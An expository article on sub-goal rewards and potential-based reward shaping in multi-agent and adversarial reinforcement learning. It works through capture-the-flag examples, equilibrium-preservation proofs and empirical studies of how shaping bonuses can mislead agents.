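# Sub-goal rewards in multi-agent and adversarial reinforcement learning

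## Rewards, sub-goals and opponents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The designer decides what earns a reward. If only winning a game is rewarded, an untrained agent may play for a very long time before it wins at all, and until then it has almost nothing to learn from. So designers often reward partial steps as well, such as reaching the enemy's flag in a game of capture the flag. These are sub-goal rewards, and the general practice of adding rewards to the true one to speed up learning is called reward shaping. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) lists examples from the early 1990s onwards, including a robot that learned to press keys on a keyboard and an agent that learned to ride a bicycle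 to a goal.

Much of the theory of reward shaping concerns an agent that acts alone. Shaping is harder when other agents act against the learner, because the value of an intermediate step then depends on how they respond, and rewarding that step can make the learner less likely to win.

### The agent and its task

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state *s*, which holds everything about the situation that bears on what comes next. It picks an action *a*, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and the agent collects a number, the reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that only the present state and action matter, whatever road the agent took to get there. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means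 adjusting the policy so as to raise the expected discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through an example of a corridor with a left, middle and right cell. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right cell gives a reward of 1, all other moves give 0, and γ is 0.9. The value V of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. The same calculation gives 0.857 for the left cell. No move from the left cell earns a reward, but the cell still has value because it leads to the middle cell, where a move can earn one. A learner handles delayed rewards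 by spreading their value backwards from the place where the agent found them.

### Why a sparse reward stalls learning

The spreading cannot begin until the agent has received the reward at least once. Suppose a win takes ten correct choices in a row, each among four actions, and a single mistake loses the game. An agent that plays at random wins with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about once in 1,048,576 games. After a hundred thousand games, there is still a 91 per cent chance that it has never won. Until it wins, every game gives the same reward, so the learning rules, which make actions with better-than-usual results more likely, have no such actions to favour. A reward that is zero (or some other constant) almost everywhere is called a sparse reward. *Competitive Experience Replay* (Liu, Trott and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that the algorithms depend on some variation in rewards,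 which random exploration seldom finds when goals are hard to reach.

If the agent is also rewarded for reaching a sub-goal after the fifth of the ten choices, random play finds that sub-goal about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 games. Once the agent reaches it reliably, random play finds the other five choices in about another 1,024 games. The search falls from about a million games to roughly two thousand, plus whatever the agent needs to learn from what it found. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the designer chose a sub-goal that lies on the way to a win.

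*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) notes that success in competitive games requires agents to win occasionally by random actions, which is difficult for a simulated humanoid in a three-dimensional world with physics. Besides simply rewarding sub-goals, designers can reward only changes in a potential function, which assigns a number to each state. This leaves the equilibria of the game unchanged. They can also use hindsight relabelling, which stores a failed attempt as if the state it reached had been its goal, or task phasing, which starts with an easy task built from demonstrations and moves in small steps to the real one.

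### Adding other players

The usual model for several agents is the stochastic game, or Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Like a Markov decision process, it has states, transitions and a discount factor, but several players choose actions at the same time. The next state depends on all their choices, and each player has its own reward function. A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process.

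In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so R₂ = −R₁. General-sum games do not have this restriction. A match that gives +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser is zero-sum, but adding sub-goal rewards can unintentionally change that. If each side also gets a point for touching the enemy's flag, both can get it in the same match, and the rewards no longer sum to zero.

Suppose that player 2 keeps to a fixed policy π₂. Player 1 can then treat its opponent as part of the environment. Averaging over player 2's choices gives player 1 a transition function of its own,

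T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

where the sum runs over player 2's actions a₂. With the rewards averaged in the same way, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process, and Garrido-Merchán states the consequence exactly: an optimal policy in that process is a best response to π₂. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. In symbols, V₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ V₁(π₁′, π₂) for every alternative π₁′ that player 1 might adopt, and the same holds for player 2 with the roles exchanged. All the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same expected payoff. A general-sum game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and then it is less clear what the agent ought to be learning.

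A lone agent in a Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but equilibrium policies may also have to be random. Lu and colleagues cite Michael Littman's small 1994 soccer game, in which an attacker must randomise to get past an unknown defender.

The reduction to a single-agent problem holds only while player 2's policy, π₂, is fixed. If player 2 is learning too, every change in π₂ changes T₁, so player 1's task keeps changing as it learns. This non-stationarity voids the convergence guarantee of Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that estimates the value of each action in each state. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between independent learning and a joint policy. Agents that learn independently, each treating the others as part of the environment, suffer from non-stationarity, while a single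 joint policy scales poorly because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. The popular compromise lets the learning algorithm use all agents' observations and actions during training, while each agent acts only on its own observations.

Self-play trains an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. This provides an opponent of similar strength, but the opponent changes whenever the agent does, and scores are hard to interpret. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a player can guarantee itself at most 4.74 but earns 6.71 against a particular opponent because that opponent makes mistakes. A self-play return likewise depends on both policies, so a rising return does not necessarily mean that either policy would do well against other opponents.

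### Capture the flag

Capture the flag will serve as the running example. Two sides have a flag each, and a side wins by carrying the enemy's flag home. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained agents on a fuller version set in the video game Quake III Arena. Teams of two play for five minutes, and the team with more captures wins. A player who tags an opponent sends it back to its own base. If the tagged player was carrying a flag, the flag drops. The side that owns the flag can then return it by touching it, and the other side can pick it up again. A side can score a capture only while its own flag is at its base.

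The natural sub-goals are to approach the enemy's flag, take it, bring it back, and guard one's own. Quake's default scoring already pays for most of them:

| Sub-goal | Event in the game | Points to the player |
|---|---|---|
| Approach the enemy's flag | no event | none |
| Take it | player picks up the flag | 1 |
| Bring it back | player captures the flag | 6 |
| Bring it back | teammate captures the flag | 5 |
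| Guard one's own flag | player tags the enemy carrier | 2 |
| Guard one's own flag | player tags an opponent without the flag | 1 |
| Guard one's own flag | player returns the flag | 1 |

A player loses no points when the opponents capture its flag, so two sides that neglect their defence can both run up high scores.

The sparse-reward problem is severe in this game. A match lasts 4,500 steps, and the agent has 540 possible actions at each. Jaderberg and colleagues trained one agent by self-play with only a reward at the end of the match, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it learned nothing. A similar agent that received Quake's points did learn, though its skill levelled off below that of strong human players. Discounting adds to the problem because, with their γ of 0.99, the value of a final win is multiplied by about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ (0.99 to the power 4,500) when calculated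 from the first step.

So far, this is the single-agent problem on a larger scale. Opponents make it a different kind of problem because they change how likely a sub-goal is to lead to a win, and they can adapt to an agent that pursues the sub-goal predictably.

In capture the flag, the value of reaching a sub-goal depends on what the opponent does. An agent that takes the enemy's flag and carries it home still cannot score if the enemy has taken the agent's own flag in the meantime. Suppose also that two paths lead home from the enemy's base and that the defender can block one. A carrier who always runs left gets home half the time against a defender who picks a path at random, but never against a defender who has noticed the habit. A sub-goal reward of 1 for taking the flag is the same in both cases, although the chance of a capture falls from one half to zero. A carrier who picks a path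 by tossing a coin gets home half the time whatever the defender does.

Something close to this happened to DeepMind's best agents, which on average beat strong human players. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in a fixed pair of these agents. After six hours of practice on a single complicated map, the testers could win consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, then coordinated their own captures to avoid them. When the map changed with every game, the testers won only 25 per cent of matches. Predictable play was therefore a much greater weakness when opponents had time to learn the pattern in a fixed setting. The agents were no longer learning during the test, so only the testers could adapt.

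### Three meanings of "adversary"

In this literature, "adversary" can mean an opposing player, a disturbance, or a rival that exists only to drive exploration. Results about one kind do not automatically apply to another.

An opposing player pursues its own objective, whether or not this helps anyone learn. In capture the flag, the other team tries to capture the flag. The value of a sub-goal depends on how the opponent responds.

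Designers add disturbances to training to make an agent robust. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a second agent learns to apply forces that upset a simulated body, such as a pendulum or a walking figure, while the first learns to perform its task despite them. Mathematically, this is an ordinary zero-sum game. Garrido-Merchán explains that, under suitable conditions, planning for the worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities is equivalent to playing a stochastic game against an opponent who picks those probabilities. But the disturbing agent has no sub-goals of its own, such as carrying a flag or defending a base, and the designer decides how much force it can apply.

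The 2017 work reported that its adversary made training more stable, but Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, say that direct adversarial training often becomes unstable, because an unregulated adversary can always raise the agent's cost by pushing harder. They instead score the adversary on the agent's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared size of the disturbance, so a harder push raises the score only if the cost grows by a larger proportion than the squared disturbance. On a simulated double pendulum, their controller had the lowest cost of the methods they compared at every force level. Its advantage was smaller on a milder single pendulum, and they offer no formal guarantee of robustness.

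The exploration rival is unusual among these adversaries because it never interferes with the agent. Liu and colleagues train two agents, A and B, separately on the same task with a sparse reward. The algorithm then compares states sampled from their play, subtracting 1 from A's reward wherever A came close to a state that B also visited and adding 1 to B's reward for each such match. This encourages A to explore places B has not been and B to follow A. Both agents still receive the original task reward, which biases their exploration towards states useful for the task. After training, the researchers keep only A. In simulated maze and robot-hand tasks, the competition raised success rates, most of all when combined with hindsight relabelling, which is good evidence that it helps an agent to explore. However, B could not block A's path or take anything from A, so the experiments do not show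 how A would perform against an opponent that could.

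## Shaping rewards that leave the equilibria unchanged

If an agent can collect a sub-goal reward repeatedly, the reward may end up worth more than winning. Suppose an agent playing capture the flag gets 1 each time it arrives near the enemy's flag and 5 for a win, and that it can win two steps after it first arrives. The discount factor is 0.9. Counting from the first arrival, an agent that goes straight on to win earns 1 + 0.9² × 5 = 5.05. An agent that keeps stepping away and coming back, so that it arrives near the flag every second step for ever, earns

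1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

Circling pays better, so a perfect learner would circle and never win. A better learning algorithm would only find the loop sooner.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two such cases from the late 1990s. A simulated cyclist rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles near it, and a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stood next to it and vibrated. In the flag example, raising the reward for a win to 6 would be enough, since winning would then earn 5.86. But to fix a whole game this way, the designer would have to find every loop in it, including those that exist only because of how an opponent plays.

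### Rewarding changes in potential

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a more general remedy in 1999. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A move to a state of higher potential usually earns a reward, and a move back costs the agent what it gained. In the flag example, let the potential be 0 away from the flag, 1 near it, 2 when the agent is carrying it, and 0 again once the match is over. The winning run then looks like this:

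| Move | Φ(s) | Φ(s′) | Shaping reward | Reward for winning | Total after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive near the flag | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Take the flag | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Carry it home | 2 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 2.43 |

The run earns 4.05. An agent that circles gets 0.9 for arriving and −1 for stepping away, which is discounted to −0.9, so each loop earns 0. Both policies have these same values without shaping, since a win two steps later is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 and circling earns nothing.

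The shaping rewards cancel because every potential after the starting one is added when the agent arrives in a state and subtracted when it leaves. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state, and no policy can change that state. The rewards still help the agent learn because they cancel only over the whole match, so it gets 0.9 as soon as it nears the flag, long before its first win.

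### The proof for games

Lu and colleagues extend the result to stochastic games with any number of players. Each player i may have its own potential Φᵢ, and its shaping reward is Fᵢ(s, s′) = γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s). They prove that the original and shaped games have the same Nash equilibria.

The proof begins with an equilibrium of the original game. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for what player i can expect if the players choose the joint action *a* in state s and all follow their equilibrium policies afterwards. With the other players' policies held fixed, the equilibrium condition is:

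E[Qᵢ(s, a)] when i keeps to its policy ≥ E[Qᵢ(s, a)] when i deviates,

for every player and every state, where E stands for the average over the players' random choices.

Subtracting Φᵢ(s) from both sides preserves the inequality, because the potential depends only on the state and is therefore the same on both sides. So Q̂ᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Φᵢ(s) also satisfies the equilibrium condition.

It remains to check that Q̂ᵢ really is player i's expected return in the shaped game. In the original game, Qᵢ is the average over possible next states of Rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′), where Vᵢ is the player's equilibrium value. Subtract Φᵢ(s), then add and subtract γΦᵢ(s′) inside the average. This gives

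Q̂ᵢ(s, a) = average over s′ of { Rᵢ + [γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)] + γ[Vᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s′)] }.

The first square bracket is the shaping reward Fᵢ. The second is the average of Q̂ᵢ in the next state under the equilibrium policies. So Q̂ᵢ satisfies the equation that defines action values in the shaped game. The original equilibrium policies are therefore also an equilibrium of the shaped game, with each player's value lower by Φᵢ(s). The converse holds by the same argument, because removing the shaping is the same as shaping with the potential −Φᵢ.

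Suppose that at the fork in the path home from the enemy's base, the carrier earns 5 for getting past the defender and 0 for being blocked. In equilibrium, both players choose each path with probability 1/2, and the carrier's expected payoff is 2.5. If carrying the flag has a potential of 2 and the match ends with this move, shaping subtracts 2 from each of the carrier's payoffs, giving 3 and −2. Getting past the defender still earns 5 more than being blocked, so the equilibrium strategies stay the same, though the carrier's expected payoff falls to 0.5.

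The shaping terms cancel under every combination of policies, lowering player i's value by Φᵢ(s), so player i's best response stays the same even against a weak or predictable opponent. The players can also have different potentials. If only one side in a zero-sum game gets shaping rewards, the rewards no longer sum to zero, but the equilibria are still those of the original game. If the learning algorithm needs rewards that sum to zero, the designer can set Φ₂ = −Φ₁.

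### Why other bonuses carry no such guarantee

Lu and colleagues also prove necessity. If a shaping reward does not have the potential-based form, there is some game in which it changes the equilibria. They adapt a construction from Ng, Harada and Russell in which the other players' actions make no difference. From a state s₁, player 1 can go directly to the final state s₃ or make a detour through s₂. Define

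Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃),

which is how much more shaping reward the detour earns than the direct route. For a potential-based reward with zero potential at the end, Δ is always 0. If Δ is positive, let the true reward be Δ/2 for the direct route and nothing for the detour. The direct route is then better by Δ/2 in the original game and worse by Δ/2 in the shaped one. With a simple bonus of 1 for reaching s₂, for instance, the direct route earns 0.5 and the detour earns 1, although the detour is truly worth nothing. If Δ is negative, the same construction reverses the preference the other way.

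Necessity means only that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to leave the equilibria unchanged in every game. This matters most when the designer cannot work out the game's equilibria in advance. Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular games, as the bonus of 1 for approaching the flag was once a win was worth 6.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) independently proved sufficiency in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, which came out while Lu and colleagues' paper was under review. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this proof and say it uses a different method.

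### What the guarantee depends on

The potential must be zero when the game ends. Suppose a win is now worth only 1, and the agent is carrying the flag with one move left before time runs out. It can carry the flag home and win, or stand still, which earns no reward but leaves it in a state of potential 2. If the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, going home earns 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 and standing still earns 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, so the agent gives up the win. With the final potential at zero, the two choices earn −1 and −2, and going home is better by 1, just as it is without shaping. Forbes and colleagues trace this correction for episodes of limited length to Marek Grześ (2017). It applies however the episode ends, so an agent that runs out of time in a promising position has the potential of that position subtracted from its reward.

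The shaping reward must also use the same discount factor as the learner. If F omits γ and is just the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the same carrier with no time limit earns 0 by standing still and 1 − 2 = −1 by going home to win, so it stands still forever. With γ = 0.9 in both F and the learner, standing still earns −0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of −2, and winning is again the better choice by 1.

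Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) knowingly broke this condition in *SAT-MARL*. Their agents moved items between machines in a simulated factory, and most of their experiments used a discount factor of 1.0 for shaping and 0.95 for learning. They judged the practical effect negligible based on a further experiment that used 1.0 for both. That experiment also added emergency signals, so it does not isolate the effect of the discount. Their agents were also cooperating, and the potential differences replaced the task reward, so there was no original objective to which the theorem could apply. The result gives little reason to ignore the condition in a competitive game.

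Finally, the potential may depend on the opponents' positions, which are part of the state, but not on the actions the players choose. For example, suppose the fork in the path is a game that ends after one move, and the carrier receives 1 for getting home while the defender loses 1. If the designer gives a potential of 2 to the pairs of actions that leave the carrier's path open and 0 to the others, the shaping subtracts that potential from the carrier's reward when the match ends. The carrier then receives 1 − 2 = −1 for getting home and 0 for running into the defender, so both players want the carrier to be caught. "Both go left" becomes an equilibrium in which the carrier never scores.

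Garrido-Merchán calls it essential that the potential not depend on other agents' actions, and illustrates the danger with a different kind of bonus. In the example, a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, each gets 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 if only one defects, and 2 for mutual defection, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. A designer may well prefer that outcome, but the bonus has changed the game, and Garrido-Merchán argues that the designer should report it as a different game, not as a faster way of solving the original.

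Researchers have relaxed some of these restrictions. Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan showed in 2003 that a single agent can use potentials that depend on its own action if it adds the potential back when it compares actions. The early proofs also assumed that a state's potential stays the same throughout learning. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) showed that the potential can change over time without altering the equilibria, provided that the shaping reward subtracts the same potential when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived. Forbes and colleagues describe a 2015 method that combines the two extensions by turning any ordinary reward function into a potential that depends on both action and time. In 2022, however, other researchers showed that this method preserves optimal behavior only for the first action of a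 run, and that later actions can be worse than optimal.

### Speed, choice of equilibrium and unfinished training

The theorem compares the equilibria of two games. Whether and how quickly a learner reaches one of them depends on the potential and the learning algorithm.

In Q-learning, shaping with a potential Φ has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to every initial estimate Q(s, a). Given the same experience, a learner with shaping rewards and one with the raised initial estimates make the same correction at every step, because the extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) comes from the reward in the first case and from the initial estimates in the second. Both learners therefore always have the same differences in estimated value between actions. Wiewiora proved this for a single agent in 2003, and Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several agents. The potential thus acts as the learner's first guess,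 which it must unlearn if the guess is misleading.

The best potential would be the value of the state, Φ = V. In the corridor example, the middle cell is worth 0.976, so a step from there into the rewarded cell earns 1 − 0.976 = 0.024, while a failed step that leaves the agent in place earns −0.098. The step succeeds four times in five, so these rewards average out to zero. The best action in any state is then the one with the highest immediate reward, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would play perfectly. Lu and colleagues point out that a designer would need to know the whole game to calculate V, so in practice the potential is an approximation. Designers have written such approximations by hand, as in work on the strategy game Generals.io, or taken them from vision models. If opponents adapt, a potential that estimates V well early in training may become inaccurate later.

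*Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) shows how much the choice of potential matters. In one experiment, an underpowered car has to roll backwards to gather momentum before it can climb out of a valley. With the original reward, the car learned to reach the top in one of ten trials. A potential that rose as the car got horizontally closer to the goal left the optimal policy unchanged, as the theorem guarantees, but the car learned to reach the top in only two trials because the potential discouraged it from backing away. With a potential that favoured pushing in the direction the car was already moving, it succeeded in all ten.

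When a game has several equilibria, shaping can change which of them the players reach. Suppose two teammates capture a flag worth 2 if both attack on the left, a flag worth 1 if both attack on the right, and nothing if they split up. Both joint attacks are equilibria. A potential that is higher on the right will draw both learners there first, and then neither gains by switching alone. Garrido-Merchán notes that Devlin and Kudenko themselves warned of this. Which equilibrium the players reach matters less in a two-player zero-sum game, because all the equilibria have the same expected payoff, although some may exploit a weak opponent better than others.

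Stopping training too early is a problem in any game. Under the potentials in the flag example, an agent that takes the flag and then stands still earns 1.62 in its first two moves, after discounting, then loses it at 0.2 a step. Until the agent has learned about the later losses, holding the flag can look profitable. The theorem also does not solve non-stationarity, so players that learn independently and fail to converge in the original game may also fail to converge in the shaped one.

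### Trials in competitive games

Devlin, Kudenko and Grześ tested the method in simulated soccer in *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* (2011). They used keepaway, in which one team tries to keep the ball from the other, and takeaway, the same game from the other team's side. Their three shaping schemes encouraged behaviour such as keeping a minimum distance from teammates and taking on specific roles. They found that shaping could reduce the agents' learning time, and Devlin and Kudenko later added that it can improve the final joint policy in multi-agent systems. This is consistent with the theorem, since shaped agents may settle on a better equilibrium of the same game. But spacing and roles concern coordination within a team, so the experiments provide less evidence about sub-goals that an opponent can exploit.

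Xiao and colleagues tested potentials more directly in games with opponents. Their method, Shaping Advice in Multi-agent reinforcement learning (SAM), gives each agent a potential that can depend on the state and on every agent's action. That breaks the condition in the theorem, so they correct the policy updates. One version adds the current potential back in. The version they used in the experiments compares the current potential with the previous one, so the agent doesn't have to guess its next action. In that version, the correction averages out to zero.

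Xiao and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee than Lu and colleagues do. Once training converges, there is a limit on how much an agent could gain in the original game by slightly changing its policy, and this limit depends on how accurately the algorithm estimates values. An agent might still gain from a large change, and Xiao and colleagues say their notion of convergence differs from a Nash equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the value estimates are linear in a fixed set of features, but the experiments used neural networks.

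The clearest gain in a competitive task came in physical deception. A team of agents has to reach a target landmark, one of several, and gets a penalty if an adversary reaches it. The adversary does not know which landmark is the target, so the agents do best to spread out and cover them all. Xiao and colleagues assigned each agent a landmark and gave it a potential that rose as the agent approached that landmark. The shaped team had a larger advantage over the adversary in the last 1,000 training episodes than agents that had only the sparse reward, and its scores fluctuated less during training.

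In a predator–prey task, where several agents chase a faster one, SAM did about as well as the method without shaping. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this game may have a single equilibrium that the agents reach with or without shaping, but they did not test this. A potential that changed in direct proportion to distance did not work in any of their tasks. They attribute this to its giving the same reward for a step towards the target from any distance. The potentials that worked rose more steeply as an agent got closer to the target.

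These scores come from training against adversaries that were learning at the same time, so a larger advantage may mean a stronger team or a weaker adversary. Matches against new opponents would be needed to determine which. The designers also solved much of the strategic problem themselves by assigning each agent its own landmark, since covering every landmark conceals the target. A potential that rewarded only progress towards the true target might have led the agents to reveal it.

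Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*, make a similar objection to an earlier version of SAM. Its potentials have to come from an expert who understands the entire problem, and for complicated games there may be no such expert. They also object that the designer fixes the advice before training begins, although useful advice depends on what the opponents are doing. They favour advisors that recommend actions while the agents learn, and whose mistakes need not ruin the result. Xiao and colleagues themselves leave advice that adapts during training to future work. Devlin and Kudenko showed that a designer can revise a state-based potential without altering the equilibria, but a person or algorithm still has to notice that the defender has learned the carrier's route and re-estimate the value of carrying the flag.

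## How sub-goal rewards diverge from winning

Many designers use a plain bonus instead of a potential-based reward, and the agent keeps that bonus whatever happens next. The circling agent showed that such a bonus can fail without an opponent. Opponents add more ways for it to fail, even when the agent can collect the bonus only once per match.

### A sub-goal reached in a losing position

Suppose a win is worth 1 and there are two routes to the enemy's flag. An agent that takes the direct route reaches the flag in 90 per cent of its matches, but a guard usually stops it on the way home, so it wins only 20 per cent. An agent that takes the flanking route reaches the flag in 50 per cent of its matches and wins 40 per cent. An agent that learns from wins alone should take the flanking route.

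Now add a bonus *b* for reaching the flag. The direct route earns 0.2 + 0.9b on average and the flank earns 0.4 + 0.5b. The direct route looks better once

0.2 + 0.9b > 0.4 + 0.5b, that is, once b > 0.5.

With b = 1, the direct route yields a reward of 1.1 and the flank 0.9. An agent that switches to the direct route reaches the flag nearly twice as often but wins half as often.

If the guard leaves, the direct route wins 80 per cent of the time. Its expected reward is 0.8 + 0.9b, compared with 0.4 + 0.5b for the flank, so it is better for any b ≥ 0. The bonus that halved the agent's wins no longer reduces them, and it probably helps the agent find the direct route sooner.

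A bonus below 0.5 can still mislead the agent if the guard is present only some of the time. Let q be the probability that the guard is present, and suppose the agent must choose a route before it can see whether the guard is there. The direct route wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6q, so it is the better choice only when q is below 2/3. With b = 0.25, the agent prefers it until q reaches 5/6. At q = 0.75, the agent therefore goes direct and wins 35 per cent of the time, when it could have won 40 per cent. In this game, every positive bonus misleads the agent for some values of q, but a small bonus reduces its chance of winning only slightly. The direct route earns the agent 0.4b more in bonuses, so it never gives up more than 0.4b in win probability to take that route.

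In *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, Kliem and Dasgupta (2023) found a similar dependence on the opponent in a simulated capture-the-flag game for marine robots. They trained a defender against two scripted attackers. The easy attacker runs back and forth along a fixed path and ignores the defender, while the hard one steers around it. Besides the game's own points, the defender could get a bonus for closing in on the attacker and a penalty for nearing the edge of the field. Kliem and Dasgupta cite the potential-based formula, but the bonuses printed in their paper depend on distance rather than changes in distance, so the theorem does not cover them.

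The edge penalty helped against the easy attacker because it kept the defender near the middle of the field, where that attacker's path runs. Against the hard attacker, it left space near the edges for the attacker to get through. In general, shaping sped up learning against the hard attacker but lowered the defender's final score by about 20 per cent. Doubling the slope of the bonuses removed that loss. Kliem and Dasgupta report inconsistent results for the easy attacker. In one passage they write that the steeper bonuses made the defender slower to learn and weaker, and in a later one that the bonuses made learning slightly faster. They conclude that the designer has to retune the bonuses for each opponent's strategy, which is hard to do for an unknown opponent.

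### Safe sub-goals

Guarding the flag is an attractive sub-goal to reward because an agent can learn it early and it rarely goes badly. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for staying with the flag all match. An agent that stays draws every time and scores 0.3. An agent that leaves to attack gets no bonus. A beginner's attack wins 20 per cent of matches and loses 10 per cent, averaging 0.1, which is less than guarding scores. A practised attack wins 60 per cent and loses 20 per cent, averaging 0.4, which is more.

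Attacking is the best policy even with the bonus for guarding, but while the agent is still learning to attack, it earns less than it would by guarding. This makes guarding a local optimum, a policy that any small change makes worse even though a large change would improve it. Without the bonus, guarding earns nothing, so even a beginner's attack is an improvement.

An opponent that punishes clumsy attacks makes it harder for the agent to move from guarding to attacking. Self-play can make this harder still, because if both copies settle into guarding, neither practises against an attack. More exploration might help the agent learn to attack. But if the designer raises the sub-goal bonus to 0.5, guarding becomes the best policy under the shaped reward, so the designer has to change the reward instead.

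Kliem and Dasgupta trained a defender with a bonus meant to save energy. The bonus added 0.5 per step for staying still and 0.4 for keeping the same speed and heading, and subtracted 0.5 for changing either. Against the hard attacker, the defender learned to wait beside its flag, let the attacker take it, and tag the attacker on its way out. The defender loses 1 point for the flag and gains 1 for the late tag, so it scores 0 in a round where an early tag would have earned 2. Its score fell by 50 to 60 per cent. Kliem and Dasgupta describe the bonus as saving energy without significantly degrading performance, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of that size. They note that weaker settings make the defender move more and score better.

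Some designers want this effect. *Diversity is Strength* (2023) trains several football agents with different rewards and gives one of them a bonus of 0.0003 for holding the ball, to make its style more cautious. This makes sense when the aim is a varied set of players, but it also shows that designers expect even a very small bonus to change how an agent plays.

### Bonuses that both sides can collect

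Once bonuses stop a match from being zero-sum, both sides may be able to profit without contesting the win. Suppose two teams each choose between guarding their flag and sending everyone forward. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a team that guards beats one that does not 70 per cent of the time. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the guarding team then averages 0.4 and the other −0.4. Guarding therefore raises a team's average reward by 0.4 whatever the other team does.

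The designer now pays 0.1 for each touch of the enemy's flag. If both teams guard, each manages one touch. If only one guards, it gets three touches and the other team gets one. If neither guards, both get eight. The payoffs, with team 1's first, become:

| | Team 2 guards | Team 2 leaves its flag open |
|---|---|---|
| **Team 1 guards** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, −0.3 |
| **Team 1 leaves its flag open** | −0.3, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.8 |

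Leaving both flags open is now an equilibrium, since a team that goes back to guarding sees its reward drop from 0.8 to 0.7. Both teams guarding is still an equilibrium, but it gives each team only 0.1. Two copies of an agent in self-play could easily settle on open flags without agreement or communication, because each learns that it gets more reward this way. Their rewards would be eight times what they get when both guard, and each would still win half its matches. Against an outside team that guards, they would win 30 per cent of their matches.

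The usual repair is to subtract the opponent's bonus. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for winning and losing, and B₁ and B₂ are the bonuses, the players receive

R₁ + B₁ − B₂ and R₂ + B₂ − B₁.

The bonuses cancel when the two teams' rewards are added, so R₁ + R₂ = 0 again. With both flags open, each team now gets 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, while a team that returns to guarding gets 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6, so leaving both flags open is no longer an equilibrium. OpenAI made this kind of correction for OpenAI Five, its team of agents for the video game Dota 2.

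This repair does not restore the original game. Guarding is now better by 0.6 instead of 0.4, which is harmless here because guarding was already the right choice. In the route example, the raider would still collect *b* at the flag, and subtracting *b* from the guard's team's reward would not weaken the raider's preference for the direct route. Subtraction stops the two sides from both gaining from a sub-goal reward, but either side can still value a sub-goal too highly.

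Designers sometimes match only some bonuses with penalties. The football rewards in *Diversity is Strength* include 1 for scoring and −1 for conceding, and 0.2 for gaining possession and −0.2 for losing it. A successful sliding tackle earns 0.1, with no penalty for the other side. If two teams took turns winning the ball with sliding tackles, their possession rewards would cancel out, but each team would keep 0.1 per tackle, and ten tackles would earn as much as a goal.

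### Predictable agents and bait

Suppose the guard in the route example can also move to the flank. When it does, the direct route wins 80 per cent of the time and the flank 10 per cent. An agent rewarded only for winning should choose at random, taking the direct route one time in three, which gives it a one-third chance of winning wherever the guard stands. With a bonus of 1 for reaching the flag, and the same chances of reaching it as before, the direct route earns an average of 1.1 when the guard is on it and 1.7 when the guard is on the flank, while the flank earns 0.9 and 0.6. The direct route is better in both cases, so the agent always takes it. The guard can then stay on the direct route, and the agent wins 20 per cent of its matches.

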